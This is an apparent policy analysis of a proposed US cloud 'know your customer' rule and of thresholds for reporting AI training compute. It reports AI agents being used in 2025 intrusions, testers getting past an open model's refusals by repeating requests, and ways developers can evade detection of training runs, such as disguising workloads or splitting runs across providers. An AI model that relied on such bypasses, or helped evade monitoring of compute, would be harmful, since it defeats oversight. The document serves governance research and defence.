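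The Russian case supports both sides of the argument. The officers benefited from sellers that accepted a false name and an anonymous payment, and having to provide documents would have made each purchase slower and more expensive. But an attacker would also give a New York address to avoid a rule aimed at foreigners. Such a rule would have made a difference only if providers had thoroughly checked people who claimed to be American.

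ITIF expected attackers to evade the checks, for instance by buying verified accounts from criminals. People who briefed NSTAC predicted that the rule would enlarge the market in stolen identities by increasing demand. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a "robust criminal market" in stolen cloud logins, many for accounts their owners no longer use. Buyers of these logins avoid the sign-up check. The bureau considered part of this problem when it asked whether providers should identify a foreign user again if an account became active after two years of disuse.

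Some attackers do not need to rent cloud services. ITIF cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has prepared to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis and kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The group relied on valid accounts, mostly logins on the victims' own networks. Volt Typhoon is therefore weak evidence that hackers can defeat identity checks at cloud companies, but it shows that the checks would not affect some of the most serious intrusions.

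NSTAC concluded that the identity checks in Trump's order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. This forecast is the most authoritative judgment available, but the evidence behind it is thin. The committee found no rigorous studies and relied on briefings from officials and companies, many of which had an interest in avoiding the rule. It also reported before Commerce dropped national identification numbers and spelled out the duties of resellers.

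Supporters had little data either. Some officials told the committee that standard records would make it easier to monitor threats and see who was using American servers, but at least one admitted having no data on whether the requirement would help. It could plausibly deter petty criminals, who may choose a seller with looser checks, but seems much less likely to deter intelligence agencies, which produce false identities as part of their work.

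### Attackers who move abroad

Attackers who leave American providers can find servers even in allied countries. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes a German company that has carried internet traffic for hosting firms linked to Russian operations, including the disinformation network Doppelgänger. The company also stayed connected to Aeza International, a hosting firm under American and British sanctions. Aurologic's representative replied that the company received few abuse reports, investigated them and complied with German law. If even sanctioned hosts can stay online in Europe, hackers will still be able to find servers despite identity checks in the United States.

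Moving attackers to foreign servers could still have some value. As the Institute for Security and Technology explains, attackers use American servers partly to make foreign traffic look domestic and to escape government surveillance. Companies can more easily block traffic from a little-known foreign host, and American intelligence agencies have wider powers to watch servers abroad than at home. But police and prosecutors would be worse off, because they depend on American court orders. NSTAC noted that the effect would vary between agencies for this reason.

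Identity checks conflict with the government's other work against cybercrime. In November 2025, American and allied agencies published guidance, available from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, on "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. The agencies want internet companies to block these hosts, partly in the hope of driving criminals to legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests. Identity checks at American providers would push some of the same criminals away. The two policies would be compatible only if other countries adopted similar checks, or if American providers used the identity data to catch criminals who stayed.

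### Privacy and lost business

Honest customers would bear most of the inconvenience. ITIF warned that providers would accumulate scanned identity documents, which hackers would try to steal. One person who briefed NSTAC feared that people under authoritarian governments would stop using American services rather than risk exposure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was especially concerned about virtual private networks, which encrypt internet traffic and help people escape surveillance. Under the bureau's reading, the rule might cover them as proxy services.

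The same critics expected American companies to lose business. Most cloud providers would have to check documents remotely, in many languages, and ITIF thought the delays would send customers to foreign competitors. European governments already worry about American access to their citizens' data, and France uses that fear to justify rules that shut American companies out of some contracts. NSTAC said Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei could gain the most in emerging markets. If customers moved abroad, American authorities could also reach fewer of them, both attackers and legitimate users.

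The Bureau of Industry and Security and other supporters have partial answers. The bureau believed that many providers already collect most of the required data, and its proposal would limit access to the records. A government official told NSTAC that foreign customers had not objected to similar checks in banking, because banks in other countries make them too. Cloud companies abroad have no equivalent system, so the comparison also shows the weakness of acting alone. Neither side has measured how many customers would leave. One company told the committee that another government's identity requirements had significantly hurt its business there, but a single account is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

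These objections are much weaker when a provider checks only its largest customers. Egan and Heim argued that a company renting enough computing power for frontier training has already given its bank similar details about its owners. Even a $4,500 review, the top of the coalition's range, would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a $50 million training run. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, has called for checks on customers who use powerful AI infrastructure.

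### What banks' experience suggests

The nearest evidence on whether identity checks work comes from banks. They neglected their reporting duties until the 1985 penalty, which suggests that Commerce would have to enforce a cloud rule before companies took it seriously. Commerce's plans were modest, with its Bureau of Industry and Security estimating that the government's yearly review of company filings would cost $409,200. At the bureau's hourly rate, that would pay for about two full-time officials, but the hours listed beside the figure would require about five. By comparison, the 2024 federal budget included $229 million and 350 staff for the Treasury office that oversees banks' checks, according to Egan and Heim.

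Enforcement has made banks spend heavily. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These totals show how far a duty to know one's customers can grow once regulators enforce it, but they do not predict what a cloud rule would cost, because they cover transaction monitoring and much other work besides identity checks.

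The results are harder to measure and look poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal money moving through the financial system, which suggests that criminals who keep trying usually succeed. The estimate does not include crimes that people gave up because they feared a bank's questions, so it does not prove that the checks fail.

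Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested identity checks in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients and asked for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for the identity documents that international standards require. A hacker could try to get a company this way and open a cloud account in its name, and a provider that verified the company might never discover its real owner.

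Cloud providers would also have several disadvantages compared with banks. A bank can see who sends money to whom, but a cloud provider generally cannot see what its customers compute, as ITIF pointed out. Banks in most countries follow common standards, so a launderer who moves to another country will usually still face some kind of check. A launderer also needs an account to hold or move money, often repeatedly, which gives the bank more chances to notice something wrong. A hacker can abandon a rented server after a few hours and lose almost nothing. NSTAC looked for data to compare the two industries and found none, and some of the financial representatives it consulted thought even their own checks were of limited use.

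## Setting the trigger: which training runs must be reported

Under the proposed rule, providers would identify every foreign customer but report only those who train certain AI models. Commerce never decided how large or capable such a model must be. Biden's revoked order set the only numerical threshold, an interim 10²⁶ operations. Hackers get useful AI without training models anywhere near that threshold, and the best public estimates put the leading foreign models well below it.

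### A definition without numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring reports on large AI models that could be used in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". To be covered, a model must meet the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it must be able to help with or automate some part of an attack. The bureau's examples include tricking people into giving access, finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets and controlling hacked machines remotely. They also include disinformation, which fits badly because the rule defines malicious cyber activity as attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, and a fake news story doesn't compromise any of these.

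Executive Order 14110 defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are automated hacking, helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses.

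The bureau thus based a definition about hacking on a category that covers much wider dangers. Read strictly, the definition still requires some ability to help hackers, so it would exclude a model useful only for designing pathogens. But almost any large language model can write a convincing phishing email or a short attack script. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that without narrow technical limits, the definition could include any sufficiently large model. The hacking requirement would then exclude very few models, and coverage would depend almost entirely on the numerical thresholds.

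Commerce planned to supply the numbers later, in interpretive rules. The bureau named only one possible condition, a minimum amount of compute for pre-training, which is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. It also called the future conditions "binding". That could have caused trouble in court, because interpretive rules, which agencies may issue without asking for public comment, do not normally have the force of law. A provider facing a penalty for a missed report could have argued that a number set this way was a new legal requirement rather than an interpretation.

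The broad definition of a training run covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it includes fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. A deal could also become reportable partway through. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, then learns from early results that the model will meet the technical conditions after all.

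### The arithmetic of 10²⁶ operations

Section 4.2(c)(iii) of Biden's order supplied a test for the meantime. It had two conditions, and a model had to meet both:

- the model requires more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- the developer trains it on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

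For most models, the separate test for American developers had only the first condition, so it was stricter. No cloud company ever had to apply the two-part version. The proposed text does not repeat the interim number, and if Commerce finished the rule as written, providers would have nothing to report until the department issued its interpretive rules.

To see what 10²⁶ operations means in practice, take Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Its rated speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. Suppose that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, which is a typical figure for a well-managed run:

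10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

A customer with 50,000 chips would need about 1,400 hours, or 58 days. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $140 million to $210 million. The newer Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which fill many of the large data centres of 2026, each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At the same utilisation, the run would take 28 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 50,000 chips.

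The second condition exempts the first of these customers. At 16-bit precision, 50,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about half of what the condition requires. A cluster that only just met the condition would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer could therefore avoid a report by using a smaller cluster and training for two months instead of one.

The result also depends on numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter, less precise numbers, and the order counts every operation equally.

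| Chip and number format | Rated operations per second | Chips needed for 10²⁰ per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | About 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | About 51,000 |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40,000 |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20,000 |
| Blackwell, 4-bit | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 |

A provider with 30,000 Blackwell chips in one building would be above the threshold if their speed were measured with 8-bit numbers and below it with 16-bit numbers. The words "for training AI" may rule out formats that developers do not use for training, but developers have moved to shorter formats over time, so the formats that count would keep changing. American export controls largely avoid the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. The 10²⁶ total is less sensitive to the format, since a given run needs roughly the same number of operations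 in either one and shorter numbers mainly make those operations faster.

The requirement for a single data centre is the most outdated part of the interim test. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train that model on several clusters because no single one had enough computing power. If a developer spreads a run across data centres that each fall below 10²⁰ operations per second, the test does not cover it, however large the total. A separate difficulty is how a provider would learn that a customer had crossed either threshold.

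### Where hackers get their AI

A trigger designed to stop misuse should cover the training that hackers actually do, and they appear to do very little. In three cases reported in 2025, the attackers used existing models and did not need to train their own. In August, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its commercial coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. Google reported that malware from a Russian military intelligence group sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely available Chinese model, and ran the commands the model wrote.

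Companies mostly detect misuse of their own products, so these reports could miss a group that trains models privately. But such a group would be paying heavily to train a model when it could download an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. Open-weight models now lag only months behind the best closed models at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

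AISI used 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. One range imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model released less than seven months earlier. The ranges have no active defenders, so a good score does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

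Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, but judged the model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

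A newer version, GLM-5.3, better shows what an attacker could do with a small budget. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI, the model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per release. The wider effect on crime is less clear. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents. The polls are a crude measure, because spies and extortionists mostly attack organisations.

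These models also took far less computation to train than the trigger requires. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives 27 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the news site Capital City Rock. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²), or about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 appear to share this design. Unless later training multiplied the total about fifteenfold, the best open-weight hacking models of 2026 would not have met the interim test, even if Z.ai had rented American servers to train them.

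An attacker needs far less computing power still to customise such a model. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in a commentary on Biden's order that minimal training costing "a few hundred dollars" can often modify a finished model and can easily remove its safeguards (CNAS 2023). Models were smaller then, but the arithmetic still supports his estimate. Fine-tuning GLM-5 on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That equals 17 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation, although a model of this size needs many chips at once and would probably use them less efficiently. More ambitious fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For GLM-5, 1 percent would be about 1/1,500 of the trigger.

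The trigger for reporting AI training does almost nothing to deter misuse. Lowering the threshold would not fix this because, as Egan and Heim argued, a much lower one would give officials more information than they could handle.

### Which models exceed the threshold

The interim test is better suited to monitoring frontier training, because no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's index of its work lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run.

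The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its capabilities index, which merges results from many tests into one score. A higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Release | Country | Training compute | Share of the 10²⁶ trigger | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66% | 150 |
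| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 15% | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6% | 148 |

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so these figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. When it infers compute from a model's test results, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the model could fall above or below the reporting threshold. Its published figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 also conflict with its later conclusion about which used more compute.

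Epoch AI gives no compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the available hardware suggests that many newer models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

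The proposed reports cover only foreign customers, which excludes Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which runs to mid-2025, the largest foreign entry is Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10²⁵, about a third of the interim threshold. If the rule had been in force in 2025 with that threshold, it might have produced no reports. Foreign developers may have trained larger models whose compute nobody has estimated, and finding those would be one reason to require reports. But a threshold that misses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the companies American officials worry about most, is too high for an early-warning system.

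Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", would help somewhat. A run of that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million to $21 million to rent, so few customers would reach the threshold. The change would add Qwen3-Max, GLM-4-Plus and France's Mistral Large 2, but would still miss DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

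A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80 models. Raising the threshold in step with the largest runs would keep the number of reports manageable, but would leave foreign developers even further below it. If the purpose is to watch the most capable foreign models, Commerce should base the threshold on those models and accept more reports.

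### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation

The table also shows that compute tracks capability only loosely. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements in method. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so any compute threshold becomes a weaker test of capability over time.

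The balance between pre-training and post-training has also changed. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training teaches it to reason, write code or follow instructions. Much post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more.

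GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of what a threshold on pre-training compute would miss. Z.ai launched it in August 2026 but delayed publishing its parameters by two weeks for further safety evaluation (TechNode, 2026). The company's release page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 completed 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, up from 29 for its predecessor. Z.ai wrote that this ability developed faster than the company expected. If Commerce had counted only pre-training compute, as the bureau suggested it might, both models would have had the same total.

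Reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of its computation goes into producing attempts rather than adjusting the parameters. A developer could argue that producing attempts is ordinary use of the model and not training. The proposed definition of a training run is broad enough to include both, but Commerce would have to make that explicit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that reinforcement learning needs less exchange of parameter updates between machines, which makes it easier to spread across sites. More of the work could then happen outside the single large cluster that the interim test requires.

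Distillation also lets a developer build a capable model with less compute. The developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's capability. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the small model's total. If the larger model is someone else's commercial product, the cloud company hosting the training sees only a small run by an ordinary customer.

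*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways developers can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, expand an existing model instead of starting again, or let a finished model do much more computation for each answer. Most of these are also ordinary ways to save money, so a developer may fall below the trigger without intending to avoid it.

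Commerce could try to close these gaps by counting all the compute used to train a model, including the training of the model it started from. The order's phrase "requires a quantity of computing power" arguably allows this. But once a developer releases an open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations, every foreign student who fine-tunes it on a rented American server would trigger a report. Counting only the new training would avoid those reports but miss GLM-5.3. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a middle course, in which a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A similar rule would exempt the student, but a company could still make a model much better at hacking with less than a third.

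### Measuring capability instead of compute

Another way to set the trigger is to test what a model can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 takes this approach to the release of new models in the United States. It calls for classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service noted that this review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

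A capability test comes much closer to the harm named in the cloud rule. It could flag GLM-5.3 despite its modest compute, and pass over a huge model that was poor at hacking. But the American framework may not cover GLM-5.3 in practice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the framework did not so far cover open-source models.

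Capability is a poor trigger for cloud companies, however, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time its abilities are clear the training may be nearly over. The provider usually has no access to the model, so it would have to rely on a foreign customer to test it and report the results honestly. Scores also vary with the tester's effort. AISI thought its results slightly understated what the open-weight models could do, because it had not tried to get the most out of them.

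Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a provider can estimate it from its own records while training is still under way. Critics of compute thresholds tend to object to relying on them alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* still describes them as a useful first screen for models that may turn out to be highly capable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology also advised Commerce to use a compute threshold.

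The two kinds of trigger could be used in sequence. A provider would file a report when a training run passed a compute threshold set low enough to include the leading foreign developers. Officials could then ask the developer for test results and concentrate on the models that performed well at hacking or other dangerous tasks. The second step would need a further legal power, because the proposed rule lets the bureau demand more information from cloud providers and their resellers but not from the foreign company that trains the model.

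## Detecting a training run: what a cloud provider can see

A compute threshold is useful only if a provider can tell when a customer has crossed it. Cloud companies generally promise not to read their customers' code or data, and the proposed rule would not require them to read it. They can still usually use the contract, the bill and the electricity supply to identify the few customers who could be training a frontier model. It is harder to prove that one of them is doing so, and a customer that splits the work among several providers may go unnoticed.

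### What counts as knowing

Under the Department of Commerce's proposed rule, a provider would have to report only the covered transactions of which it has "knowledge". The rule defines that word broadly, much as the department's export regulations do. A provider would know of a training run if it had positive knowledge that the run exists or is substantially certain to happen, or if it was aware of a high probability of either. Officials could infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

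If a foreign AI company reserves 50,000 H100 chips in one cluster for three months and tells the sales team that it is building its next model, the provider has positive knowledge that a large training run is coming. If the customer gives no reason, the order may still make such a run highly probable, and a provider that had told its sales staff never to ask would risk being accused of wilful avoidance. But the definition does not expressly require providers to gather new evidence, so one that has never taken detailed measurements of its customers' chips could probably continue without them.

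The duty could be much stricter if read literally, because covered transactions include deals that only "could result" in a reportable training run. Commerce's explanation also refers to deals that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model. On this reading, a provider that has leased a foreign person enough hardware for such a run already knows of a reportable deal, whatever the customer does with the chips. Providers would then have to report every very large foreign lease, and would hardly need to detect training.

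The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers cannot monitor what customers run and have no staff who can judge whether a model meets Commerce's technical conditions. But in six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues heard that these companies often already measured activity in their clusters and used the results to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Both accounts may be accurate, because most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, while only companies with very large clusters of AI chips could host a reportable run.

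Cloud providers currently keep most of what they know to themselves. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that American cloud companies had no binding obligation to verify customers or share information about them with the government. It called what the companies probably know about their largest customers "informal awareness" and said this was a poor substitute for structured verification and reporting.

### From the contract to the code

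The table lists five kinds of evidence a provider could use, from least to most intrusive. The main difficulty is distinguishing training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions or do other work.

| Evidence | What it reveals | Does it separate training from inference? | Cost to the customer's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Number and type of chips, dates, perhaps a stated purpose | Only if the customer states the purpose truthfully | Very low, since the provider already has the contract |
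| Chip-hours billed | The most computation the customer could have done | No | Very low, since the provider needs them for the bill |
| Cluster size and networking | Which machines can work together on one job | Partly | Low |
| Power and traffic patterns | What kind of work the chips are doing | Usually, in tests | Moderate, since they reveal activity but not its content |
| Inspection of software | The code, the data and the model | Yes | Very high, since it exposes trade secrets and personal data |

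The contract is useful because the provider sees it before the run begins. When Heim and colleagues wrote, an order for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was a strong sign of large-scale training. It is a weaker sign now because companies also need huge clusters to serve their users.

Billing records are the hardest evidence to falsify. Heim and colleagues judged that altering them would be highly difficult or impossible for customers, who can fake much of the personal information they give at sign-up. A provider can convert the chip-hours on a bill into a maximum number of operations, as in the calculations for the 10²⁶ trigger. If that maximum is too low for a frontier training run, the provider can rule one out. A high maximum doesn't establish that a run took place, because the customer may have spent the operations on several small models or a chatbot.

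Network traffic can help a provider tell training from inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that inference needs markedly less communication between chips than large-scale training does. A training run also exchanges little data with the internet, whereas a popular chatbot answers users all day. Providers already meter internet traffic and sometimes charge for it.

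Power use gives a more direct view of the work. In training, a model processes text and then calculates how to adjust each parameter, and the second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and its repeated steps leave a pattern in the power supply. Numerical precision is a less useful clue. Developers have already trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, so Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), reject the common idea that training needs more precise numbers than inference.

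Reading the customer's software would settle most doubts, but Heim and colleagues considered it unacceptable. Providers usually design their services so that they cannot inspect or keep customers' software. Scher and Thiergart suggested a narrower check that would monitor the chip's memory for repeated changes to a model's parameters. They expected it to take up to three years to develop.

### How well classifiers work

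Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of how providers could use this evidence. They separated "compute accounting", which estimates how much computation a customer has used, from "workload classification", which identifies the kind of work. They suggested that a provider first list the few hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model, then verify who is renting them and ask what they are for. The provider would check the answers with automated classification and have staff investigate the uncertain cases.

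The evidence for classification was limited in 2024. Researchers had reached 95 percent accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, but only at telling ten types of AI model apart. Most of the tests used standardised software on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

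Two experiments in 2026 addressed the question more directly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used measurements that Nvidia's chips already make, including power, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using up to eight chips at a time. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, as well as training that the researchers had disguised.

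Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at determining whether a chip was training a model. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. It had no access to the customer's code, data or model. On types of chip it had not been trained on, it was still at least 99.4 percent accurate for ordinary jobs.

Even a 3 percent false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because few customers train large models. If a provider tested 1,000 large jobs once each and 10 were training runs, it would expect to find all 10 and wrongly flag about 30 others. It could do better by averaging many samples, since the error rates apply to 30-second samples and a two-month run provides more than 170,000 of them. Averaging removes random errors, but it does not help with an unusual but innocent job that resembles training from start to finish.

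In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. An outside probe matters because whoever controls the machine's software can forge the chip's own readings or replay readings from a harmless job.

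Both teams also tested disguised training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the people hiding the training had studied the classifier, and a retrained version caught 43 to 87 percent of new disguises. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips, which is the more relevant case for large models. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent after they added a rule.

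Disguising a training run is also expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. If the same losses applied to a frontier run with a $140 million rental bill, the bill would rise to between about $195 million and $455 million. This estimate is rough because the figures come from adapting small models on a single chip, and nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

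Changes in AI may do more than deliberate disguise to blur the distinction between training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already makes this difficult, because a model attempting its training tasks probably draws power much as it does in ordinary use. A classifier could therefore miss much of the post-training that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking than its predecessor.

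Even a perfect classifier would settle only part of the question in the proposed rule. It could show that a customer was training a model, and billing records could show roughly how large the run was, but neither would show whether the model could help hackers.

### Locked machines and leased buildings

Some customers can use confidential computing to prevent a provider from inspecting their software. It uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, to hide code and data even from the owner of the machine. Nvidia has included the feature since the H100. The provider can still count the chips and measure their power use and network traffic.

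The same technology could make oversight less intrusive by letting a customer prove one fact, such as the total computation in a run, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks of this kind, in which the hardware itself certifies the result. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial data centres.

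Customers who rent bare-metal servers control all the software on them, so they may be able to tamper with the layer that reads the chips' sensors. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer could not do this. If customers can, the provider would have to rely on equipment it still controls, such as the network and the power supply.

A long lease on an entire data centre weakens the billing evidence too. A customer that leases 50,000 H100s for a year pays for 438 million chip-hours, enough for about six runs of 10²⁶ operations. The provider knows from the first day that the customer could cross the threshold, but the bill is the same whether the customer trains one large model or fifty small ones, or leaves the chips idle. If the customer brings its own chips and rents only the building and electricity, the provider may not be covered, because the proposed definition of IaaS describes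 services whose customers do not manage the underlying hardware.

Site-wide power measurements might help in these cases. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load on a single meter when one dominant training run shares a data centre with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, then compares it with the load when inference replaces the dominant run. Inference draws less power on average, but the smaller jobs add their own periodic changes in power use, which makes the large run harder to detect.

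### Runs divided among providers

A developer can avoid a threshold by dividing a run into smaller jobs. The jobs can run one after another, each continuing from a partly trained model, or run at the same time and exchange updates. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could fairly easily detect a run spread across its own data centres, because it holds all the records. If the customer uses several accounts, the provider must first link them, which depends on its identity checks.

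Across companies, simple arithmetic defeats the threshold. If a customer divides a run of *C* operations evenly among *n* providers, each hosts *C*/*n*. No provider files a report as long as that share stays below the threshold *T*, so the customer needs more than *C*/*T* providers. With a threshold of 10²⁶:

- a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations needs two providers, each of which hosts 7.5 × 10²⁵;
- a run of 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of Grok 4, needs six;
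- a run of 10²⁷ needs eleven.

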